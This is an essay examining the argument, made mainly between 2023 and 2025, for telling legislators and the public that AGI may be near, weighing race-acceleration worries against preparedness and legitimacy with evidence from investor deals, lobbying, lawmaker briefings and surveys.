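# The democratic-preparedness argument for telling governments and the public that AGI may be near

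## What does the argument claim, and what silence was it answering?

The democratic-preparedness argument is a case for telling governments and the public that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as skilled humans, may be only a few years away. Its proponents made it mainly between 2023 and 2025, in reply to people who also thought AGI might be near but considered it wiser not to publicize that view.

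Both sides thought that AGI might come soon and might be dangerous. Those who kept quiet feared that a government that heard this would fund AGI instead of guarding against it, and that companies and rival states would then speed up their own work on it. Those who wanted to speak out replied that companies and their investors were already moving fast, and that silence mostly kept the news from legislators, civil servants and the citizens who would have to live with the result.

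A legislator who hears that AGI is two years away learns little unless the speaker explains what they mean by AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the main advocates of disclosure, sets a higher bar in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025): a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task and job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares such definitions and shows how much the details can affect whether a system counts as AGI. The systems of 2024 and 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and their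 abilities were uneven, strong on knowledge but weak on storing long-term memories.

Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People have short timelines if they believe AGI is likely within a few years, roughly ten at most. A timeline is a spread of probability over dates, and the single year people quote is usually its midpoint. Notice is the time a government or public has between learning that AGI may be near and AGI arriving. If AGI is ten years away and officials first learn in year eight that it may be near, they have two years' notice, however early specialists knew.

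### Why people kept quiet

Reticence, meaning not publicising short timelines for fear of what the news would set off, had some theoretical support. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. One is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea or possibility does harm even when it is already public. Bostrom's example is defence against biological attack. An enemy has countless ways to cause damage and does not know which would work best. If a country's experts talk constantly about viral weapons, they help the enemy narrow the search, even if they publish no new facts.

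For AGI, the worry was that warnings would draw governments' attention to it. Anyone could already read about thinking machines, but most ministers and generals had no reason to rank them above the other claims on their budgets. A credible expert who tells them that AGI may arrive this decade gives them one. The harm would be race acceleration, in which rivals develop AI faster or less carefully because they come to believe that the prize is large and near. Bostrom described a military version, in which a country with a comfortable lead builds its next generation of weapons early. Its discoveries leak, the lead stays the same size, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

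Siméon Campos stated the policy of reticence most plainly in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), posted less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid publicising its risks to the general public. He argued that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and that governments, especially their defence ministries, have a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous. A warning might therefore bring them into the race sooner. Holden Karnofsky, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), called that reaction the competition frame and contrasted it with a caution frame, in which everybody could lose by rushing.

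Campos also expected that telling governments and the public would do little good. Advocacy takes years, and a major shift in public opinion probably takes more than seven, so Campos thought it 70 percent likely that national policy would do little before AGI if AGI arrived before 2030. Campos thought effort would go further with the researchers and managers at the fewer than fifteen companies in a position to build AGI by then. Campos was only 60 percent confident that the advice against publicity suits short timelines better than long ones. The advice also applied only while governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, Campos thought talking about the risk of accidents was probably a good strategy.

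It is hard to establish how common reticence was, since people who say nothing leave few documents. It was more a habit than a rule. Some people with short timelines kept them private, and others gave a date but were evasive about their reasons. People also had motives besides fear of a race. Bostrom had observed that serious academics avoid subjects that attract crackpots, and Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour later described colleagues who toned down their stated beliefs about AGI so that officials would take them seriously on more modest proposals. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whatever the intention. On a related subject, Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom discussed trying to slow it down, and that doing so was close to taboo. ChatGPT's reception then weakened the main reason for keeping quiet, because a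 commercial race was now obvious. Some people who had leaned against talking to governments changed their minds within months.

### The premises

Proponents seldom set out their case step by step. Its parts are these:

1. AGI may be near.
2. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already act on that expectation, and so do their investors.
3. Silence therefore restrains them little, and mostly keeps legislators, officials and citizens uninformed.
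4. Notice allows governments and citizens to prepare.
5. People exposed to a large risk have a claim to know about it and to influence the decisions that create it.
6. The gains in preparation and legitimacy exceed the harm from any added race acceleration.

If all six hold, people with good grounds for short timelines should say so, to governments and in public.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual. "May be near" only has to mean that AGI is likely enough to plan for, and a government can have reason to prepare for an event it thinks unlikely. The actions of developers and investors are a matter of record. The effect of silence is much harder to check, because that requires comparing the actual race with one in which everybody had spoken up earlier. Advance notice is also useful only if a government can act on it.

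The fifth premise is the moral one. It concerns legitimacy, which a decision has when the people bound by it have reason to accept it because they could know about it and influence it. No fact about chips or budgets could refute this premise. It also gives a reason for disclosure that does not depend on preparation. A confidential briefing for ministers might satisfy someone who cares only about preparation, but anyone who believes that citizens have a claim to know would want the public told even if parliament then did nothing.

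Premise 6 weighs acceleration against legitimacy. A person can accept every other premise and still prefer silence, either because they expect a large acceleration or because they place little value on legitimacy. Part of the disagreement is about the size of the acceleration, which nobody has measured. Bostrom's paper doesn't settle this, since it expressly leaves open how common the harms of information are and how they compare with its benefits. An attention hazard is a reason to hesitate, but whether it is a sufficient reason depends on the case.

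Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) tried to put a number on the benefits of sharing such information relative to the harm from accelerating AI. Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest were the least sensitive to published information about what models can do, because they worked with the models and knew already. They were also pushing hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast added less than the last. Outsiders learned far more from publication, and clarity and consensus seemed to affect government and company policy more than the pace of research. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Kokotajlo, who had once feared that announcements would spur rivals on, also came to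 think that they change little.

The guess rests on one person's judgement, and it concerned the measured abilities of existing systems. A forecast of AGI is harder to check and would interest a defence ministry much more. Premises 2 and 3 also don't fully answer Campos's worry, which was about governments that had not yet joined the race. If the companies are already moving as fast as they can, publicity will not speed them up, but a state with a large military budget might still join once it had heard. Premise 3 doesn't cover new entrants, so the weighing in premise 6 has to include whatever harm they would do. The case for reticence is limited too, since by Campos's account it lapses once governments are discussing AGI anyway. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much officials already knew, and how long their ignorance would have lasted if the specialists had kept quiet.

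### What there is to disclose

"Telling people about AGI" can mean disclosing a forecast, a current capability, a safety problem or a technical method. These disclosures carry different risks, and the democratic-preparedness argument covers only the first three.

A researcher can publish a forecast of when AGI may arrive, and how likely that is, without revealing the most sensitive reasons behind it. Suppose a researcher expects AGI soon because two known techniques would work unusually well together. The researcher can publish the probability and say that part of the reasoning is private, without naming the techniques.

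A current capability is something a model can do now, whether or not the public has access to that model. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, but not how it achieved it. The company could report through the government's AI Safety Institute, which would not have to name the company.

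Safety problems include a safeguard that fails, a model that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and a weak point in a company's case that its system will not cause a catastrophe. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked that employees be free to raise problems like these with regulators and the public as well as with their own boards. They accepted that trade secrets should stay protected.

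Technical methods are the algorithms, training code, or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) that a competitor would need to build AGI. The argument leaves them out because legislators can plan for AGI without them and a rival can use them immediately.

Leaving out methods reduces the risk of disclosure but doesn't remove it. Christiano wanted to publish test results for AI agents, but conceded that these are hard to separate from details of agent design that might themselves be small advances. ARC Evals, the testing group Christiano was writing for, was more cautious and published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude without the transcripts or the details of the agents. Competitors can learn something even from a bare announcement. Bostrom noted of the atomic bomb that merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to copy it.

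Some advocates would go further. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), a supplement to a scenario about the coming decades, recommends making nearly all AI research public, including algorithms and code, while keeping the weights inside secure datacentres. It estimates very roughly that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, compared with about 14 percent under the most secretive alternative that still allows new models. But the plan assumes a verified agreement between the United States and China that limits how fast either side may advance, and it argues that in such a world bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects. The six premises do not support publishing methods while the race remains unrestricted.

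### Telling is not pausing

The premises also don't support a pause in AI development. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote a joint proposal on disclosure even though they disagreed, both before and afterward, about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* presents disclosure as a way to give policymakers the evidence to determine whether further regulation is warranted, which leaves open the possibility that it isn't.

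An argument for disclosure supports a pause only if the danger is also great enough to justify giving up or delaying the benefits, and a halt would not simply give the lead to somebody worse. Grace used a small game to show how much depends on such premises. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. If anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 and neither takes anything from the other. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of −1 and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. The best move is therefore to copy the other player. With the same payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and it is never better if the chance is above 90 percent.

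Grace says the payoffs are invented, but two people could accept all six premises of the democratic-preparedness argument and still be on opposite sides of those thresholds. One would want the public to know so that it could demand a halt, and the other so that schools, courts and tax systems would be ready in time. The two causes share a tactic, since Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes spreading the message that it is becoming seriously dangerous. An official warned about AGI may therefore reasonably ask which goal the speaker has.

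## What did AI companies know that legislators and the public did not?

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, was trying to raise up to $5 billion. Its pitch to investors, which soon leaked, described models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That May, Akash Wasil, who worked on policy projects at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, began visiting congressional offices, where staff asked him what a large language model was and how many companies were building frontier models.

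Premises 2 and 3 of the democratic-preparedness argument claim that AI companies knew things that legislators and the public did not, and that silence helped to cause this difference. Developers and their main backers acted on the expectation of AGI, although financial markets as a whole showed little sign of that expectation. Legislators knew very little. But the developers had been open about their ambitions for years, so silence explains only part of the ignorance.

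### The developers and their backers

A pitch to investors is weak evidence of what a company believes, because the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made that complaint in 2026 about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose warnings about a uniquely consequential technology would also appeal to investors. The 2023 pitch also didn't quite predict AGI, because automating large portions of the economy would take very capable AI but not necessarily AGI.

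The backers' investments are better evidence because they put money at risk. By September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft, and Amazon was investing $1.25 billion in Anthropic and could raise that to $4 billion. But an investor who expected only very profitable office software might have made the same investments.

Under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested, in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements until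 its apparent end.

Microsoft and OpenAI kept rewriting the AGI clause. In 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, they added a test for "Sufficient AGI", The Decoder reported. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits the deal allowed investors, which for Microsoft then came to $92 billion. The AI did not need to have earned the money already, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. The test measured a system's earning power and ignored its range of abilities. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would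 continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress, which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead.

Lawyers write clauses for events that nobody expects, so the original provision is weak evidence of when either company expected AGI. If Microsoft had been sure in 2019 that AGI was two or three years away, it would have had good reason to refuse terms that ended its rights just as they became most valuable. The later negotiations, over what would count as AGI, who would decide, and what Microsoft would lose, are more informative, because companies seldom bargain for years over something they consider fanciful. The Decoder also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. The contract is therefore good evidence that both companies thought AGI likely enough to plan for, which is all premise 2 requires, but poor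 evidence that they expected it by any particular year.

The premise holds less well for other investors. People have less reason to save if they expect AGI to make everybody much richer soon, and even less if they expect it to kill them. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applied this test in the same spring as Anthropic's pitch. On 10 May 2023 the real interest rate (after expected inflation) was 1.2 percent for one year and 1.6 percent for thirty years. The paper judged the one-year figure completely inconsistent with AGI arriving within 20 years. It also looked for unusual swings in asset prices, and for a widening gap between assets that AGI would make more valuable and assets that it would replace, but found that prices looked normal. Whether or not the paper's forecast is right, these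 prices show that markets had not yet priced in AGI.

Bond prices did react to AI later, but not in a way that suggests growing belief in AGI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on a finding by Andrews and Farboodi that long-term US bond yields shifted around the release of new models from frontier developers. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases left yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, against an average of around 4.25 percent. By the reasoning above, yields should have risen if investors expected sudden wealth or catastrophe. The 2025 paper added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. With both kinds included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

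Only a fairly small group acted on the expectation of AGI in 2023, namely the developers and a handful of very large backers, so it is too broad to say that investors already knew. This gives some support to the case against disclosure, because banks and pension funds that had not yet reacted could still put more money into the race once somebody persuaded them.

### Who explained AI to Congress

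Companies also hired lobbyists. For *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 1,332 lobbyists working on these issues in 2022, about the same as in the two years before. The number rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when it was about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

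Most of these people were not lobbying about AGI. All of them also handled other subjects, and their clients included hospitals, retailers and Netflix. The numbers were flat until ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, so the increase doesn't suggest that the companies used private knowledge to get to Congress early. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that OpenAI began lobbying only in 2023. The company spent $380,000 that year and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025.

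The lobbyists matter to premise 3 because they were available when members of Congress started asking questions. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that industry lobbyists spent much of their time explaining how the technology worked. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of a trade group whose members included Microsoft and OpenAI, said this was his organization's main activity and compared it to pushing on an open door. Most industry lobbyists also wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need rules like the European Union's. Academics and non-profits gave briefings too but could not keep up, and Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared the experience to explaining something to someone in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

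While some specialists kept quiet about AGI, legislators learned about AI from companies that sold it or used it, and most of what those companies told them was reassuring.

### What legislators knew

Nobody gave legislators a test on AGI. The best evidence comes from advocates who went to see them and wrote down what they found.

Wasil had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, which he described under the name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He got the meetings largely by sending unsolicited emails. He had expected people to dismiss talk of human extinction as science fiction, but few did. Staffers usually thought AI was very important but, with many other priorities, had not had time to learn about it. Many were grateful to have someone answer basic questions.

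Only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Others seemed worried about extinction but were content that someone else was handling it. Wasil counted perhaps four staffers who both cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to advance a bill. Most of the people he met held junior or mid-level positions, although two introduced him to members of Congress.

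Two years later, many congressional staffers still knew little about these risks. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group pressing Congress for AI safety laws, reported that it had held 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the reasons explained simply enough to consider them. Green-Lowe was appealing for donations, and so had an interest in stressing both how little Congress knew and how much the group had taught it. But the account agrees with that of Wasil, who was not seeking money for a campaign of his own.

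The fullest record of what legislators knew about AI comes from the UK. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began briefing UK lawmakers in autumn 2024. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the meetings up to mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third of the lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez judged that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had occasionally used a chatbot for a small task such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few could follow the wider debate.

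ControlAI then asked each lawmaker to publicly sign a statement acknowledging a risk of human extinction from AI and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. One in three signed, although people with experience of Parliament had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 the campaign had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign by then. Some of them came through colleagues or constituents, so these figures don't show that most of those briefed sign. García Martínez recalled that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, existing supporters started making introductions, and each new one took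 less effort. Some supporters went on to raise superintelligence in parliamentary debates.

These are all advocates' accounts of people who agreed to meet them. The signing rate is probably higher than it would be across Parliament, since a lawmaker who thinks the subject is nonsense is unlikely to spend 45 minutes on it. The larger sample covered only about 50 or 60 of the 650 members of the Commons. The familiarity figure is one person's impression, and selection could distort it in either direction. Members curious about AI may have been more willing to meet, but those who already knew the subject had little need of an introduction. García Martínez and Wasil both warned that politicians and their staff are polite to a visitor whatever they think of the visitor. The signatures are firmer evidence, because anyone can check a public commitment and politicians risk some embarrassment by making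 one.

Another limitation is that the accounts record how much legislators knew about AI and its dangers, but little about what they thought of timelines. Wasil rarely emphasized superintelligence or loss of human control, and later wished he had done so more. ControlAI's statement gave no date, so a lawmaker could sign it while expecting AGI in 2060. People who did not know what a language model was probably had no considered view on when AGI might arrive, but the meetings did not measure that directly.

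### What the public expected

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compares the American public's expectations with those of the company's own staff, using mostly the same questions for both. Among the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of American workers thought this about their own jobs. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August 2026, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

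So the disagreement was about the future. This fits premise 3, since anyone can try a released model but few people hear its makers discuss where the next ones are heading. Still, even the public's answers implied unusually fast economic growth. When the researchers put people's answers through an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1 percent.

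The gap reflects missing knowledge only if the staff are better forecasters, and the survey cannot show that they are. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees will grow rich if they are right. A Nobel-level discovery would also not necessarily mean that AGI had arrived, because a specialized system might make one without being able to do most other kinds of work. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence that the gap is not peculiar to one company. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts, and the two groups' predictions were also far apart. Both groups worried that government regulation would not go far enough.

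Sacher and colleagues also asked people who used AI at work how much time it saved them. Among the staff, 59 percent knew of a task that now took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of the other adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seemed to agree on how AI would affect the economy but to have different experience of using it. If so, using a capable system for an afternoon may change people's minds more than reading a published forecast. García Martínez met the same obstacle in Westminster, where one staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and considered even those mediocre.

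### Secrecy or inattention?

None of this proves that silence kept people ignorant. A simpler explanation is that legislators were uninformed because they were busy. OpenAI had said on its website since 2018 that it aimed to build AGI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A legislator who looked could have learned within minutes that serious companies were trying to build AGI and that their leaders thought it might be extremely dangerous.

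The briefings support this explanation. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. The American staffers Wasil met were short of time rather than hostile. The 2023 statement was a single sentence, signed by the most powerful people in the industry and reported by newspapers around the world. Yet when García Martínez showed it to parliamentarians more than a year after its publication, some were surprised to see who had signed it.

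Companies did keep some information private. Anthropic's pitch and the profit threshold in the Microsoft contract became public only through leaks, and developers may have a capability for some time before announcing it. But this secrecy hardly explains why a legislator wouldn't know the basics, which had been published.

The objection shows that premise 3 is wrong if the premise means that specialists hid a fact nobody else could find. The objection is weaker if the premise means that specialists chose not to draw attention to a fact others had overlooked. Specialists kept quiet to avoid drawing that attention, because people feared an attention hazard, meaning harm that comes from getting people to focus on something. Busy officials and quiet specialists could both have caused the same ignorance, since an official with many priorities needs somebody to make the case for moving one of them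 up the list.

Company statements were also a poor substitute for independent ones. Parliamentarians sometimes told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez responded by pointing to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares. Legislators can more easily dismiss the remaining warnings as salesmanship when more of these specialists stay silent.

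It is still uncertain how much of the ignorance was due to reticence. Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance, the great majority of whom had never spoken to congressional staff. One prominent figure told him not to go, while several people encouraged him. Most thought the work was important and neglected but weren't sure how to do it, and many feared that somebody would do it badly. Their silence came from a mixture of caution, inexperience and other commitments, and fear of starting a race may not have been a large part of it.

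Advocates were also short of money. The Center for AI Policy had never employed more than ten people full time, and in 2025 it was a month from closing because its usual donors had declined to renew their support. Mass_Driver, an American advocate whom García Martínez quotes, estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver also counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. If everyone with short timelines published their forecasts, these shortages would remain, and most legislators would not read the forecasts.

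Premise 3 therefore needs an addition. Ending reticence informs governments only if somebody also takes the message to them, repeatedly and in terms they can use. This makes the argument more demanding, but the extra work is feasible. Wasil reached dozens of offices in two months with little policy experience, and two people at a time gave most of ControlAI's briefings. This work cost very little compared with the sums developers were raising.

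Legislators also hear about AI from groups that want particular policies. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, the Center for AI Policy wanted mandatory audits, and most corporate lobbyists want few new rules. An office with three staff would find it hard to judge a visitor's forecast separately from the policy the visitor wants.

The addition applies to the harms of disclosure as well as its benefits. If legislators don't read a forecast, defence officials probably won't either, and it will do little to accelerate an AI race. A good briefing might get the attention of either group.

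## Who made the argument between 2023 and 2025, and how?

People who told governments and the public between 2023 and 2025 that AGI might be near had several reasons for doing so. Some wanted officials to have time to prepare. Others thought citizens were entitled to a say in decisions that risked their lives, or that it was dishonest to keep quiet about what they believed. The reason a speaker gave often affected how much they disclosed and to whom.

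### Speaking up in 2023

Before ChatGPT, one writer in the online AI-risk community was slightly against talking to governments, fearing that officials would respond by investing in AGI. In the spring of 2023 the writer said they had completely changed their mind, because a race had started anyway and talking to governments now seemed like one of the best options left.

The writer's reason was the need to prepare, in particular for a "warning shot", an alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe but convinces people that AI is dangerous. A government that had already considered shutting down the largest computing clusters might do so within weeks of such an incident, while an unprepared one might take years. The writer admitted not knowing what this preparation would involve in practice. The change of mind also depended on the race having begun, so it gave no reason to think that the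 earlier fear had been mistaken.

In April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, reached a much larger audience with *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) in the Financial Times. He advised people in government to hold hearings and ask the heads of AI companies, under oath, when they expected to build AGI. He also wanted lawmakers to demand a complete record of the security problems companies had found in their current models, and to invite independent experts to cross-examine the companies. This comes closest to an argument from legitimacy, because elected officials would decide what to ask. Hogarth disclosed that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He expected the race to continue anyway, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments and the public.

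Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google at the beginning of May 2023. According to DW, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He denied that he had left to criticize Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Hinton was free to resign, but most people who shared his worries had careers to protect. The Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, a warning about extinction published at the end of May, partly for them. In the preamble, the Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. For a belief to be common knowledge, people must also know that others share it. If 300 researchers privately fear these risks but each expects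 the others to laugh, all 300 may keep quiet for years. A public list of names solves the problem because everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too.

More than 350 people signed the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, because they had previously expressed their concerns only in private. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports this remark and his explanation that a short text could unite experts who disagreed on specifics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already raised concerns in public. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that he told Congress earlier that month that the technology could "go quite wrong" and that his company wanted to be vocal about it.

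The one-sentence statement gave no date, did not mention AGI, and proposed no policy beyond making the risk a global priority. Legislators learned that serious people were worried, but not how soon they expected trouble. Hendrycks justified the statement as a way to prepare. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI did not also catch people off guard.

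### When is silence dishonest?

Later that year, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who wanted all AGI development to stop, made honesty the centre of the argument. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they objected to colleagues who toned down their statements. By their account, these colleagues believed that stopping AGI would be best but was infeasible, so they campaigned for something more modest and took care to say nothing false. Leahy and Alfour still considered this lying, because hiding the belief predictably leaves others believing something untrue.

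Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to build more powerful models only while its safety measures keep up. Many safety researchers publicly endorsed these policies. According to Leahy and Alfour, far fewer said publicly that in a saner world AGI development would already have stopped, although many believed it. As a result, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that their view was fringe. Each person who stayed discreet made it harder for the next person to be candid. The Center for AI Safety had tried to solve the same problem with its list of names, but Leahy and Alfour blamed the people who kept quiet.

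Leahy and Alfour also argued that people should be honest even if honesty seemed to raise the chance of disaster. But most of their reasons were about consequences. They argued that political manoeuvring has more side effects than people expect, that junior staff copy their leaders, and that candour attracts allies. Someone like Campos, who expected publicity to bring defence ministries into the race, could doubt that the consequences favour candour. To persuade such a person, Leahy and Alfour would need to show that the duty of honesty holds even when honesty does harm.

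Honesty also requires more disclosure than preparation does. An official needs only a forecast to start preparing, but Leahy and Alfour think specialists should also say which policy they really want, even if no legislature would adopt it. This duty would apply to people with no inside information, since anyone can hide a belief.

Several readers thought that Leahy and Alfour used the word "lying" too broadly. One replied that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. Another said that they took iron supplements once a week and rarely mentioned it, and that this left most acquaintances with a false belief but was not lying.

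These examples show that leaving something out is often innocent, but it can mislead when an adviser does it. A minister who asks a specialist about the dangers of AI and hears only about biological weapons may reasonably conclude that the specialist has no larger worry. One reader who had talked to people in AI policy said that many advisers in Washington seemed to fear an AI takeover most, but talked about AI-designed weapons because officials would find that easier to accept. The advisers also considered those weapons a real danger. The reader would call this lying only if an adviser, asked directly about a takeover, implied that the risk was lower than they believed. Still, the reader was troubled that officials who could act were getting advice from people who thought superintelligence might transform the world by 2028 and did not tell them.

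The advisers had some reason for caution. Busy congressional staff often judge an idea by who brings it to them. If an inexperienced advocate presents a proposal badly, staff may dismiss it when a better-prepared group brings it back six months later. But if every adviser presents only views that officials already respect, officials never hear other views often enough to start taking them seriously.

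Other readers argued that some of the accused believed well-enforced safety standards could greatly reduce the risk without a general halt, and so were being honest when they recommended such standards. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano for the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe. This dispute is a serious problem for the accusation, because showing that someone is hiding a belief requires knowing what they believe.

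One reader proposed a narrower duty, by analogy with climate change. In the reader's view, climate scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. The reader concluded that AI researchers should be open about the risk of catastrophe but need not declare support for a pause. This duty fits the democratic-preparedness argument better, because the argument is for disclosing what may happen and leaving the response to governments and voters.

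### Employees and the Senate

Confidentiality agreements made it harder for many employees of AI companies to speak out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held substantial private information about their systems' capabilities and risks, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The usual whistleblower protections did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of these risks were not yet regulated.

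The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should try this channel first once it existed. Until then, they said, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public without retaliation from companies.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. Five still worked for a frontier developer, and only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. The four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, which suggests that they took the risk of retaliation seriously. The signatories disclosed no forecast or new capability, because they were asking for permission to disclose such things later. They justified the request mainly on grounds of legitimacy, saying that without effective government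 oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public.

William Saunders, who had signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, made the argument to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He testified alongside Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Both were under oath, which is how Hogarth had wanted governments to question AI leaders seventeen months earlier.

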